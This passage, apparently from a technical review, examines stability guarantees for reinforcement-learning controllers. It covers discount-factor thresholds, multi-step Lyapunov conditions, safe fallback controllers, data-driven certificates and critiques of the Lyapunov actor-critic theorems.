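At $\gamma = 0.3$, a deviation doubles about every nine steps and grows some 2,000-fold in a hundred, yet the controller's discounted cost from $x = 1$ is only 2.84. The gain 1.618, which brings the state rapidly to zero, has a discounted cost of 3.78. Its control effort in the first step adds 2.62 to the cost, compared with 0.85 for the diverging controller, and discounting gives too little weight to the later benefit to make up the difference. A tester who ranked the two by return would therefore choose the diverging controller, and more training would not change that choice.

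Practitioners usually set $\gamma$ much closer to 1, so a threshold of 1/3 may look harmless. But the threshold depends on the plant and on the time step. For $x' = ax + bu$ with $a > 1$ and the same cost, the same algebra puts it at

$$\gamma = \frac{a-1}{b^2 + a(a-1)} .$$

In the plant $x' = 1.01x + 0.01u$, the deviation grows by one per cent per step without control and responds weakly to each action. This approximates the continuous plant $\dot x = x + u$ with a controller running 100 times a second. Its threshold is 0.980. If a designer picked $\gamma = 0.98$, the optimal controller would let the deviation grow slowly. Picking 0.99 would avoid this.

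Raising $\gamma$ can also make a stable loop unstable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a linear plant with two state variables whose optimal loop is stable for $\gamma$ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. The plant is stable without a controller, since both eigenvalues of its state matrix have magnitude 0.97, so the optimal controller causes the instability in the middle range.

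### How the discount breaks the decrease condition

As in the stability argument for policy iteration, the undiscounted value function of a stabilising policy is a natural Lyapunov function if every deviation costs something, because it falls at each step by the cost of that step. With a discount, rearranging the Bellman equation gives instead

$$V(x') - V(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big[(1-\gamma)V(x) - c\Big].$$

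The quantity $(1-\gamma)V(x)$ is a weighted average of the costs along the run that starts at $x$, because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one. So $V$ falls only if the current step costs more than this average. This condition holds for a controller whose costs are high early and low later, but fails for one that defers its costs. In the example with $\gamma = 0.3$, the first step from $x=1$ costs 1.85, the average is 1.99, and $V$ rises by 17 per cent.

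De Brusse and colleagues describe the same failure using an imaginary loop in which every next state is multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma$. The discounted value function is a Lyapunov function for this imaginary loop. At $\gamma = 0.3$ its multiplier is $0.548 \times 1.08 = 0.59$, so it converges even though the real loop, with a multiplier of 1.08, does not.

The rearranged equation also suggests a test that needs no model. If $c(x,\pi(x)) > (1-\gamma)V(x)$ at every state except the equilibrium, then $V$ decreases from each of those states. Checking this condition doesn't require predicting the next state, because the designer wrote the cost and the learner supplies $\pi$ and $V$. In *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016) derive sufficient conditions of this general kind for nonlinear plants, relating the value function to the step cost and the discount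 factor.

This argument requires $V$ to be the true value function. A trained critic satisfies the Bellman equation only approximately, so the inequality must hold with a margin larger than the critic's error. Measuring that error at a state requires the next state, which is unknown without a plant model unless that state has been tried.

The test is also very conservative for some plants. On the two-variable plant, de Brusse and colleagues found that it passes only for $\gamma$ of 0.97 or more, although the loop is stable from just above 0.12. Their own relaxed condition passes from 0.30, and on $x' = 2x + u$ it gives the exact threshold of 1/3. They also present a necessary and sufficient condition, which adds to $V$ a quadratic term that may be positive in some directions and negative in others. But the relaxed condition contains the plant's input matrix $B$, and the exact one contains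 the closed-loop matrix, whose eigenvalues are enough to determine whether the loop is stable.

### A value function plus a correction

Some cost functions do not penalise every part of the state. For example, if the cost penalises a cart's position but not its velocity, the cost is zero at the instant when the cart passes through the target with the motor off. Even an undiscounted value function does not decrease at that step.

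Postoyan and colleagues repair this by adding a second function $W$. In the form that de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, use, $W$ must satisfy, for every state and every permitted action,

$$W(x') - W(x) \le -w(x) + c(x,u),$$

where $w$ is positive away from the equilibrium. In words, whenever a step costs little, $W$ must fall. Control engineers call this detectability: a state cannot stay away from the equilibrium for ever without running up costs. Adding the two changes together cancels the step cost, and what remains is

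$$\big[V(x') + W(x')\big] - \big[V(x) + W(x)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(x) - w(x).$$

Discounting introduces the first term on the right, which can keep the sum from decreasing. This term vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so for a large enough $\gamma$ the sum decreases and is a Lyapunov function.

For general nonlinear plants, Postoyan and colleagues prove semiglobal practical stability. This means that for any bounded set of starting states and any distance from the target, however small, the optimal controller brings all of those states to within that distance if the discount factor is close enough to 1. They prove stronger forms of stability under stronger assumptions. These results apply to the optimal controller, which a learner with a neural critic only approximates.

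For linear plants, a computer can search for $W$ by solving a set of matrix inequalities. Long and colleagues report that the method certifies $x' = 2x+u$ only for $\gamma > 0.809$. This threshold can be derived by hand. The cost here already penalizes every deviation, so the best correction is vanishingly small and $w(x)$ is at most $x^2$. The proof replaces $V$ with its undiscounted value, $4.236x^2$, because the discounted cost can't exceed that. The sum therefore decreases if $4.236\,(1-\gamma)/\gamma < 1$, which gives $\gamma > 4.236/5.236 = 0.809$. For $\gamma$ between 1/3 and 0.809, the loop is stable but the method fails to show it, because it uses this upper bound on $V$ and leaves out the cost of control effort.

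Discounting does help a learner that has no stabilising controller to start from. With a gain of 0.6, this plant diverges, its state growing by a factor of 1.4 at each step, and undiscounted policy iteration changed the gain to 6.8, which is much worse. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the cost of the diverging controller becomes finite, since each step's discounted cost is $0.4 \times 1.96 = 0.784$ times the last. The cost coefficient is 6.30, and one round of improvement gives a gain of 1.43, which stabilises the plant. The learner can then raise $\gamma$ towards 1 in stages, a common technique according to de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues.

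De Brusse and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for deterministic nonlinear plants. Policy iteration can start from any policy with a finite discounted cost, and its policies stabilise the plant after a number of rounds that can be calculated in advance. The theorem assumes a discount factor $\gamma$ small enough to make the first policy's cost finite and large enough to make the optimal policy stabilising. Such a value does not always exist. For example, on $x' = 2x+u$, the policy $u=0$ has a finite cost only for $\gamma$ below 1/4, and for those values the state diverges even under the optimal policy.

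### Letting the function rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues keep the correction term and also weaken the decrease condition. A swinging pendulum that builds up momentum has to move away from the upright position before it can reach it, so a function that must fall at every single step is hard to find. Their generalised Lyapunov function $V$ is still zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, but it only has to satisfy

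$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i) < V(x), \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x) \ge 1,$$

where $x_i$ is the state $i$ steps after $x$ and the weights $\sigma_i$ are not negative. With $M = 1$ and a weight of 1 this is the ordinary condition. With two steps and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, a function that goes from 1 up to 1.2 and then down to 0.5 passes, because the weighted average is 0.64.

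The condition proves asymptotic stability because at least one of the next $M$ values must be lower than the present one. Otherwise, their weighted average would be at least as high as the present value. The same argument applies from that lower state, which gives a sequence of states along which $V$ falls to zero. Between consecutive states in this sequence, the closed loop can stray for at most $M-1$ steps. Long and colleagues limit how far it can stray by assuming that the closed loop is Lipschitz, meaning that one step can stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor.

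For two steps with fixed weights that add up to 2, the relaxed condition amounts to the ordinary one applied to a different function,

$$L(x) = V(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_2 V(x_1).$$

Subtracting $L(x)$ from $L(x_1)$ gives the left side of the two-step condition minus $V(x)$. A simpler $V$ can succeed because the plant's motion supplies part of the Lyapunov function. However, checking the condition requires knowing or measuring the closed loop's state over several steps.

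The relaxed condition also doesn't guarantee that a state inside a set of the form $V(x) \le \rho$ stays there, as the ordinary condition does. The state may leave for a few steps before coming back, which matters if there is an obstacle just outside the set.

Long and colleagues first apply the idea to $x' = 2x + u$. With two steps and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, they report that the certified range widens from $\gamma > 0.809$ to $\gamma > 0.623$, and that longer horizons bring the bound closer to 1/3. These bounds come from matrix inequalities that contain the plant's matrices $A$ and $B$, so they cannot be computed without a plant model.

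The theorem behind the two-step bound probably has a wrong sign in one inequality. As printed, a user can satisfy that inequality for almost any weights by making one auxiliary matrix very large. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the theorem would certify this plant as stable at $\gamma = 0.1$, where the optimal loop is unstable and multiplies the state by 1.73 at every step. The averaged decrease condition is sound, and the loop is stable above $\gamma = 0.623$, but the printed matrix test should not serve as a proof of stability for another plant.

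### Tests on learned policies

For nonlinear plants, Long and colleagues train the certificate. They take a trained policy and its value function, and add a neural network as the correction term. A second network outputs the weights $\sigma_i$ for each state. They simulate the policy from random starting states for $M$ steps and adjust both networks to reduce violations of the averaged condition, with a required decrease of two per cent. The calculation uses neither the equations of motion nor the inner workings of the policy.

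The first plant was a pendulum whose motor can produce only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so it has to swing back and forth to get up. The horizon was 15 steps. The tested policies came from three algorithms: soft actor-critic, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and TD-MPC, which combines temporal-difference learning with short-range planning. For each policy, all 10,000 sampled test states satisfied the condition. The second plant was a cart that has to swing up a pole from any starting angle, with a horizon of 20 steps. All 1,000,000 sampled states satisfied the condition for the soft actor-critic and TD-MPC policies. The PPO policy failed to stabilise the cart and pole from some starting states, so it has no certificate for this plant.

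The tests covered only a sample of states, so they bound the share of states that violate the condition but don't rule out violations. They also excluded a ball around the upright equilibrium, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole, because learned policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it. Even testing every state outside the ball would therefore show only that the loop reaches the ball, which is weaker than asymptotic stability. Each check also needs a run of 15 or 20 steps from a state the tester chooses. A simulator can start with the pole at any angle and speed, but on a laboratory rig the tester must first bring the system to that state.

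The paper's formal proofs are for different controllers. For these proofs, Long and colleagues trained a small neural controller and its certificate together, using known equations of motion, and set the weights $\sigma_i$ by grid search. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the averaged condition holds throughout a region of states. The table gives the size of the region from which the proof guarantees convergence.

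| Plant | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's verified region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about ten per cent. Verification took longer with more steps, because the software has to bound every intermediate state. Convergence is proved for each region, but the sizes are estimates from a million random points. The pendulum's region covers about 16 per cent of the angles and speeds that the verifier examined.

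This pendulum is also much easier to control than the one in the sampled tests. Its motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it can lift the pendulum without first swinging it to build momentum. The controllers had two or four layers of eight units each, and the proofs apply to equations that advance in steps of 0.05 seconds. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a policy from reinforcement learning is hard to verify with existing tools when the certificate and its weights are also learned. Their paper gives no formal proof for any policy trained from reward alone.

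### A critic that must decrease, with a controller in reserve

One can also enforce the decrease while the controller is running instead of proving it beforehand. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) does this with a learner that uses an undiscounted Q-function as its critic and keeps a stabilising controller $\pi_0$ in reserve. $\pi_0$ may come from any conventional design method.

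The algorithm remembers the last critic that it accepted, together with the state and action at which it accepted it. At each step it measures the new state and tries to refit the critic to recent data by reducing the temporal-difference error. The new critic must meet two requirements:

$$\hat Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t) \le \hat Q_{\text{last accepted}} - \nu, \qquad C_1\|s_t\|^2 \le \hat Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t) \le C_2\|s_t\|^2 .$$

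The first requirement is that the critic's value has dropped by at least a fixed amount $\nu$ since the last acceptance. The second ties the critic to the distance from the target, so that the optimiser can't meet the first just by scaling the critic down. If the optimiser finds weights that meet both requirements, the learner accepts them and uses the critic to choose the action. Otherwise, it leaves the critic unchanged and uses $\pi_0$. The algorithm needs no model because it uses only measured states.

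The stability proof relies on the critic succeeding only finitely many times. The accepted value drops by at least $\nu$ at each acceptance and can't fall below zero, so if it starts at 100 and $\nu$ is 0.1, the critic can succeed at most 1000 times. After the last success, $\pi_0$ stays in control and brings the state to the target. This limit matters because switching endlessly between two stabilising controllers can make the loop unstable. A smaller $\nu$ gives the critic more room to learn but lengthens the worst-case time to reach the target.

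In this scheme, convergence comes from $\pi_0$. The critic's decrease limits how long the learned policy may act, but it does not prove that the learned policy is stable. The learner can improve the route to the target.

Osinenko and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach the origin from about 1.4 metres away, with a high-cost patch of ground near the direct route. The reserve controller did not account for the patch. Over 25 random seeds, the combined learner always reached the target, and in the best episode of each seed it drove around the patch. It achieved a lower cost than the reserve controller alone. Plain SARSA, a standard temporal-difference method without the two requirements or the reserve controller, never reached the target. A predictive controller that used the robot's equations to plan 15 steps ahead had the lowest cost.

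*On stabilizing reinforcement learning without Lyapunov functions* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Malaniya, 2022) describes an earlier scheme, which also assumed that the critic was flexible enough to reproduce a true Lyapunov function at any scale. Nobody can check this for a plant whose Lyapunov function is unknown. The 2024 version drops the assumption because the controller switches to $\pi_0$ when the critic fails.

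The theorem still assumes that $\pi_0$ drives the plant to the target from every state. A hand-tuned controller that balances a pole only within ten degrees of upright does not meet this requirement, because the critic's actions could carry the pole to twenty degrees before the handover. The proof also treats the plant as deterministic. Osinenko and colleagues refer to separate work for random plants and for controllers with a limited region of attraction. In their experiment, the reserve controller came from the robot's equations of motion in polar coordinates. Without such equations, someone would first have to show by other means that $\pi_0$ stabilises the plant.

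## What can measured trajectories prove about stability?

The most direct way to check a controller on an unmodelled plant is to run it many times and count the failures. The earlier example of 300 successful runs follows a general rule. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$, because $\ln 20 \approx 3$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ after $n$ runs without a failure is therefore about $3/n$. One failure in $n$ runs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

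The rule works for any plant and any number of state variables, but it has both limits of the earlier example. If some starting states occur ten times as often in operation as they did in the test, the failure probability in operation may be ten times the bound. A test of fixed length can also miss slow divergence. If the closed loop multiplies every deviation by 1.001 at each step, a pole that starts 0.01 radians from upright will be 0.0165 radians away after 500 steps, which most testers would count as balanced. The pole would take about 4,600 steps to reach one radian if the loop stayed linear.

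A run of 500 steps counts as one trial, not 500, because each state largely determines the next. Using the same tests to choose a controller and to bound its failure probability also weakens the bound. Suppose training saved 100 versions of a controller, and a tester runs them all from the same 300 starting states and keeps one that never failed. A version with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ trials with a chance of at most $e^{-pn}$, so the chance that at least one such version passes is at most $100\,e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives $p = \ln(2000)/n$, or about $7.6/n$. With 300 starting states, the tester can only claim a failure probability below about 2.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a controller chosen before the tests.

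### Certificates fitted to trajectories

The same problem arises when someone fits a Lyapunov function to measured runs, because the fitting chooses one function out of a large family. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, work out how often such a function will fail on a new run. They consider a deterministic closed loop $\dot x = f(x)$ with $f$ unknown, and they measure $n$ trajectories from random starting states. They then search the family for a function $V$ that satisfies

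$$\nabla V(x)\cdot \dot x + \alpha(V(x)) \le -\gamma$$

at every moment of every measured trajectory. Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, which sets the required rate of decrease, and $\gamma$ is a small positive margin. (In this setting $\gamma$ is not a discount factor.) Differentiating the measured trajectory numerically gives $\dot x$, so the search doesn't need the plant's equations.

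The argument about 100 saved controllers also gives the rough size of the answer. With $N$ candidate functions, the bound is $\ln(20N)/n$. If a function has $k$ coefficients and each can take 1,000 values, then $N = 1000^k$ and the bound is about $(6.9k+3)/n$. It therefore grows in proportion to the number of coefficients and shrinks in proportion to the number of trajectories. Real coefficients vary continuously, but if $V$ depends smoothly on them, functions with nearly equal coefficients behave almost identically, and the margin absorbs the difference. The theorem states that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the probability of a violation anywhere on a new trajectory is at most

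$$C\left[\frac{k\,\log^3 n}{\gamma^2 n} + \frac{\log\big(\log(B/\gamma)/\delta\big)}{n}\right],$$

where $B$ limits the size of the left side of the decrease condition and $C$ collects constants that describe how smooth the functions are.

The theorem covers neural networks with smooth activation functions, but its formula isn't useful for them. With 1,000 weights, 50,000 trajectories and every other constant set to 1, the first term is about 25, and a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that all trajectories stay inside a bounded set, which is already a weak form of stability. Near the equilibrium, both terms on the left side of the condition go to zero, so no function can keep a fixed margin on a run that continues until the state has converged.

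In one experiment, Boffi and colleagues simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot, returning to a standing position under a hand-tuned controller after a random sideways push. They trained a neural Lyapunov function on 50,000 of these recoveries and tested it on 10,000 new ones. A recovery counted as a violation if the function failed to decrease as required at any of 199 steps. The median upper bound on the violation probability, at 99 per cent confidence, was 1.11 per cent. With no violations, 10,000 tests would have given a bound of 0.05 per cent, so most of the 1.11 per cent comes from real violations rather than from a shortage of tests. A violation doesn't mean that the robot fell, since a run can converge even when a particular function rises along the way.

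### From most starting states to all of them

A function that works on 99 per cent of runs is not a proof of stability, because Lyapunov's conditions must hold at every state in the region. Boffi and colleagues close part of this gap with a geometric argument. If violating starting states make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the volume of the tested set, they can't fill a ball with more than that volume. Every starting state that is not too close to the edge of the set therefore has a non-violating state within a distance $r$. In a unit ball with $p$ state variables,

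$$r = \varepsilon^{1/p}.$$

The next assumption is that the closed loop is incrementally stable, meaning that trajectories that start close together stay close. A trajectory with a bad starting state then follows a good one nearby, so if $V$ is smooth, it nearly satisfies the decrease condition too. The required decrease is larger than the remaining error far from the equilibrium, but it shrinks near the equilibrium, where the error can exceed it. $V$ therefore decreases at a slightly slower rate at every state the trajectories visit, except in a ball around the equilibrium.

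This argument needs a lot of data when the plant has many state variables. For the cart and pole, with four variables, a violating share of 1 per cent gives $r = 0.32$, almost a third of the radius of the tested set. With 20 variables, the same share gives $r = 0.79$. Halving the radius of the excluded ball takes $2^{2p}$ times as many trajectories, or 256 times as many for the cart and pole. Boffi and colleagues note that an exponential dependence on the number of variables is unavoidable unless one assumes more about the plant.

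Incremental stability is also a very strong assumption. It states that

$$\|x_1(t) - x_2(t)\| \le \beta\big(\|x_1(0)-x_2(0)\|,\,t\big)$$

for some function $\beta$ that shrinks to zero with the initial distance and doesn't increase with time. One of the two trajectories may be the equilibrium itself, which never moves. The inequality then says directly that a state starting near the equilibrium stays near it. If $\beta$ also goes to zero over time, the state converges. The step from most states to all states therefore assumes the stability that a tester would want to establish. It still yields a usable function with a known rate of decrease. In a pendulum experiment, Boffi and colleagues built an adaptive controller around a function learned from 1,000 trajectories, and it kept the pendulum near its resting point despite an unknown oscillating disturbance.

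Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, observe that getting the failure probability below 1 per cent for a plant with many variables takes tens of thousands of trajectories, which realistically only a simulator can supply. They therefore look for a function that also decreases under disturbances to the simulated motion. The disturbance may have a fixed maximum size, as process noise does, or it may grow in proportion to the state, to represent simulator error. When the maximum size is fixed, they require convergence only to a ball around the equilibrium. The violation probability still shrinks roughly as $k/n$, provided that the undisturbed loop is incrementally stable in a stronger, exponential sense. The guarantee applies to the real machine only if the chosen disturbance is large enough to cover the difference between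 machine and simulator, which simulated runs can't establish.

### Scenario and conformal bounds

When the search for a certificate is a convex problem, sharper constants are available from scenario optimisation, a method that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. A quadratic function $V = x^\top P x$ makes the search convex because, for each measured transition, the decrease condition is linear in the entries of $P$. If the function has $d$ free coefficients and satisfies the constraints from $n$ independent trajectories, the chance that its violation probability exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

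$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved this bound in 2008. With $d=1$ the sum is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which gives the $3/n$ rule again. A quadratic function of the cart and pole's four variables has 10 coefficients, so the 95 per cent bound is about $15.7/n$. Fitting the function to the data therefore takes about five times as many trajectories as testing a function chosen in advance. With 3,000 trajectories, the tester could claim a violation probability of at most about half a per cent.

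A tester can also sample the plant's uncertain parameters. Badings (2025) develops techniques for verifying Markov models whose parameters are unknown but have a prior distribution. These models describe a plant by the probabilities of its next states, which depend on the parameters. The techniques use samples of the parameters, assume nothing about the shape of the prior, and give guarantees that again combine a small permitted failure share with a confidence level. A tester could treat the pole's length or the cart's friction in a simulator this way. The guarantee would then cover plants drawn from the prior, but the real plant might not resemble any of them.

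Conformal prediction bounds the size of an error instead of counting failures. The tester assigns each run a score, for example the largest angle of the pole after step 200. With $n$ runs and one future run drawn in the same way, each of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely to be the largest. The future score therefore exceeds the largest measured score with a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$. After 19 runs, the largest measured angle bounds the angle in the next run with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whatever the distribution of angles.

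This 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the tester might have drawn. An unlucky set could give a bound that many future runs exceed. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of future runs will exceed the largest measured score, the tester needs 59 runs.

### One average in place of infinitely many inequalities

All of these bounds concern finite runs, whereas stability is a claim about unlimited time. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, offer a theorem that appears to reach it from data alone. Let $c(s)$ be a nonnegative cost, such as the expected distance from the target after the next step. The theorem requires a function $L$ and positive constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ with

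$$\alpha_1 c(s) \le L(s) \le \alpha_2 c(s), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[L(s') - L(s)\big] \le -\alpha_3\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[c(s)\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the state after $s$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of states that the closed loop visits in the long run. The theorem assumes that the loop settles into a single stationary distribution and that the random starting states cover the region of interest. It concludes that the mean cost tends to zero from every starting state in that region.

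The difficulty is that the left side of this inequality is zero for every bounded $L$. In a stationary distribution, the next state has the same distribution as the present one. Hence the average of $L(s')$ equals the average of $L(s)$, and the inequality reduces to

$$0 \le -\alpha_3\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[c(s)].$$

Costs can't be negative, so this holds only if the long-run mean cost is zero. Conversely, if the mean cost is zero, $L=c$ satisfies the inequality. The theorem is correct, but its condition is equivalent to its conclusion, and $L$ affects neither. Han and colleagues use the same cancellation in their proof, where the changes in $L$ along a run add up to the last value minus the first. Training a neural network as $L$ and measuring its average change therefore adds no information about long-run stability beyond what the measured costs already provide.

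Their algorithm, Lyapunov actor-critic, turns the inequality into a training objective. A neural critic $L_c(s,a)$, built as a sum of squares so that it can't be negative, learns to predict future cost. The actor then adjusts its weights to reduce

$$\lambda\big[L_c(s',\pi(s')) - L_c(s,a) + \alpha_3 c\big]$$

on recorded transitions, together with a term that keeps its actions random. The algorithm raises the multiplier $\lambda$ when the bracket is positive on average and lowers it when the bracket is negative.

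The bracket can be negative on the recorded data, even though the stationary average is zero, because the runs are short and often start far from the target. Also, older policies chose many of the recorded actions $a$, while the current policy chooses the action at $s'$. The actor's weights affect only the term $L_c(s',\pi(s'))$, so training in effect pushes the actor toward actions with a low predicted future cost, as soft actor-critic does, with the balance between cost and randomness set automatically. This is a sensible way to train a controller, whether or not the inequality proves anything.

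All the experiments were simulations. They covered a cart and pole, the Half-Cheetah, a robot arm reaching for points, a swimming robot, Minitaur and two networks of interacting genes. Han and colleagues trained each method from 10 random initialisations. Lyapunov actor-critic and soft actor-critic had about the same total cost on the cart and pole, the Half-Cheetah, the arm and the swimmer. Lyapunov actor-critic did better on Minitaur and the gene networks, where soft actor-critic sometimes failed to find a working policy. In one gene-network test, a protein's concentration had to follow a reference signal from 20 random starting states. The concentration converged to the reference in every run with the Lyapunov-trained policy but diverged with the soft actor-critic policy.

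The Lyapunov-trained policies also coped better with changes they had not met in training. They kept working when the pole's length changed, while soft actor-critic failed at every changed length. Under periodic pushes, with 100 trials at each strength, they let the pole fall less often than either soft actor-critic or a linear-quadratic controller designed from the equations. These comparisons left out the soft actor-critic policies that had failed to converge, so those failed runs do not explain the difference.

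When Han and colleagues struck the cart with a single force of 80 to 150 newtons, policies whose critic summed costs over a few steps failed less often than policies whose critic summed them over more steps. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because it doesn't distinguish between admissible choices of $L$.

### Noise that never dies down

If a disturbance keeps moving the plant, the long-run mean cost is positive and no choice of $L$ can satisfy the inequality. The small plant $x' = 2x + u$ with the gain 1.5 shows this clearly. Add random noise $w$ with mean zero and variance 1, so that the closed loop is

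$$x' = 0.5x + w .$$

This controller is good because it halves every deviation and lets the noise build up only slightly. With $L = x^2$, the expected change in $L$ from a state $x$ is $1 - 0.75x^2$. In the long run $x^2$ averages $4/3$, so the expected change averages zero.

The problem is not visible in finite runs. The table gives the expected averages for runs that start at $x = 10$, with cost $c = x^2$.

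| Length of run (steps) | Average change in $L$ | Average cost | Largest $\alpha_3$ that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4.93 | 7.91 | 0.62 |
| 200 | −0.493 | 1.99 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | −0.0493 | 1.40 | 0.035 |
| 20,000 | −0.0049 | 1.34 | 0.0037 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.33 | none |

Every finite run passes for some positive $\alpha_3$, because the state initially falls from 10 to around 1 and $L$ falls with it. This initial drop has less effect on the average as the run gets longer. A loop that settles into a permanent oscillation of size 1 would also pass if it started at 10. A tester can conclude from a negative average on short runs that the state moved closer to the target overall, but not where it finally settles.

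The controller can also add noise. Lyapunov actor-critic requires a minimum level of randomness in the actions, which keeps the state moving even on a plant without disturbances.

For a plant with permanent noise, the natural goal is uniform ultimate boundedness, under which the state enters some neighbourhood of the equilibrium and remains there. Han, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems with Uniformly Ultimate Boundedness Stability*, adapt the data-based theorem to this goal. They replace the distance from the equilibrium with any nonnegative function $c$ that measures danger, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. States with $c(s) \ge \eta$ form what they call the edge set, and the new inequality counts $L$ and $c$ only there:

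$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\mathbf 1(s') - L(s)\mathbf 1(s)\big] < -\alpha_3\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s)\mathbf 1(s)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1(s)$ is 1 in the edge set and 0 elsewhere. The averages run over the first $N$ steps, and $N$ is the last step at which the state has any chance of being in the edge set. If the inequality holds, $N$ is finite and the state never again reaches the danger level $\eta$. Before then, the expected danger stays below $\alpha_2 b/\alpha_3 + \eta$, where $b$ is the highest danger level among the starting states.

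This works for bounded noise. If $|w| \le 1$ in the example, a state that starts at 10 is within 2.07 of zero after seven steps and stays there. With Gaussian noise, a shock large enough to push the state past any given bound has a small probability at every step, so no finite $N$ exists for any bound $\eta$, and the proof shows that the inequality must fail. In the example with Gaussian noise, the state is more than 4 from zero about one step in 1,900. Many operators would accept that, but the theorem can't be used to certify it.

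Here too the condition mostly restates the conclusion. If $N$ is finite and some runs start in the edge set, the sum of changes in $L$ reduces to minus its initial value, so the inequality holds for any small enough $\alpha_3$. The condition adds the size of $\alpha_3$, which limits the expected danger along the way. Han and colleagues trained controllers on this condition for simulated legged robots, manipulators and a quadrotor, and report fewer safety problems than with earlier constrained methods. A later paper from the same group, *Robust reinforcement learning with UUB guarantee for safe motion control* (Zhang, Han and colleagues), bases a boundedness criterion on the worst-case disturbance of the observed state.

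A bound on the average suits Gaussian noise better than a bound that the state must never cross. If $\mathbb{E}[L(s')] - L(s) \le -aL(s) + b$ at every state, with positive constants $a$ and $b$ and $a \le 1$, then the long-run average of $L$ is at most $b/a$. The example satisfies this condition with $a = 0.75$ and $b = 1$, so the bound is exactly $4/3$. But the condition must hold at every state, so there are again infinitely many inequalities to verify, which the data-based theorems were meant to avoid.

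### A theorem for finite samples

The 2020 theorems use averages over unlimited data. In 2026, Han and colleagues published the finite-sample theorem described earlier, which uses $M$ runs of $T$ steps each. Their cost is the squared distance from the target, capped at a value $\bar c$, and their $L$ again lies between $\alpha_1 c$ and $\alpha_2 c$. They assume that the distribution of states approaches the stationary one fast enough for the summed difference over $T$ steps to stay below $2T^g$, with a constant $g$ between 0 and 1. The theorem then has two premises about the data:

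$$\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L(s_{t+1,m}) - L(s_{t,m}) + \alpha_3 c(s_{t,m})\big] \le -\epsilon, \qquad T \ge \left(\frac{(\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c}{\epsilon}\right)^{\!1/(1-g)} .$$

The left-hand premise requires $L$ to decrease on average by a margin $\epsilon$. The other requires long runs, so that the sampled states resemble the stationary distribution. If both hold, the loop is mean-square stable with a probability of at least

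$$1 - \exp\!\left(-2M\left[\frac{\epsilon - 2(\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c\,T^{g-1}}{(2\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c}\right]^2\right).$$

No set of runs can satisfy both premises. The following check is not in the preprint, but it needs only the preprint's own definitions. Within each run, the changes in $L$ add up to $L(s_{T+1}) - L(s_1)$, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This difference can't be lower than $-\alpha_2\bar c$, since $L$ lies between 0 and $\alpha_2\bar c$. The cost terms only raise the sum. The average decrease is therefore at most $\alpha_2\bar c/T$, which means that

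$$\epsilon \le \frac{\alpha_2\bar c}{T}.$$

Solving the length premise for $\epsilon$ gives

$$\epsilon \ge (\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\,\bar c\,T^{g-1} = \frac{(\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\,\bar c}{T}\,T^{g}.$$

This lower limit is always above the upper limit, because $\alpha_3$ is positive and $T^g$ is at least 1. The theorem, as stated in the preprint, therefore applies to no data. Longer runs don't help, because they shrink the achievable margin faster than the required one, and more runs don't help, because $M$ appears in neither limit. Han and colleagues write out the shortened sum when they derive their learning rule, but they do not compare it with the length premise.

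The settings of their experiment, $T = 250$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$, $\alpha_3 = 0.005$ and $\bar c = 1000$, illustrate the conflict. Their $L$ contains the term $0.01\,c$, so $\alpha_2$ is at least 0.01. Even in the most favourable case, with $g$ close to 0, the length premise requires 150,000 steps, 600 times the length they used. Runs of that length could not meet the other premise, because with $\alpha_2 = 0.01$ the largest possible margin would be 0.000067, below the required 0.0001.

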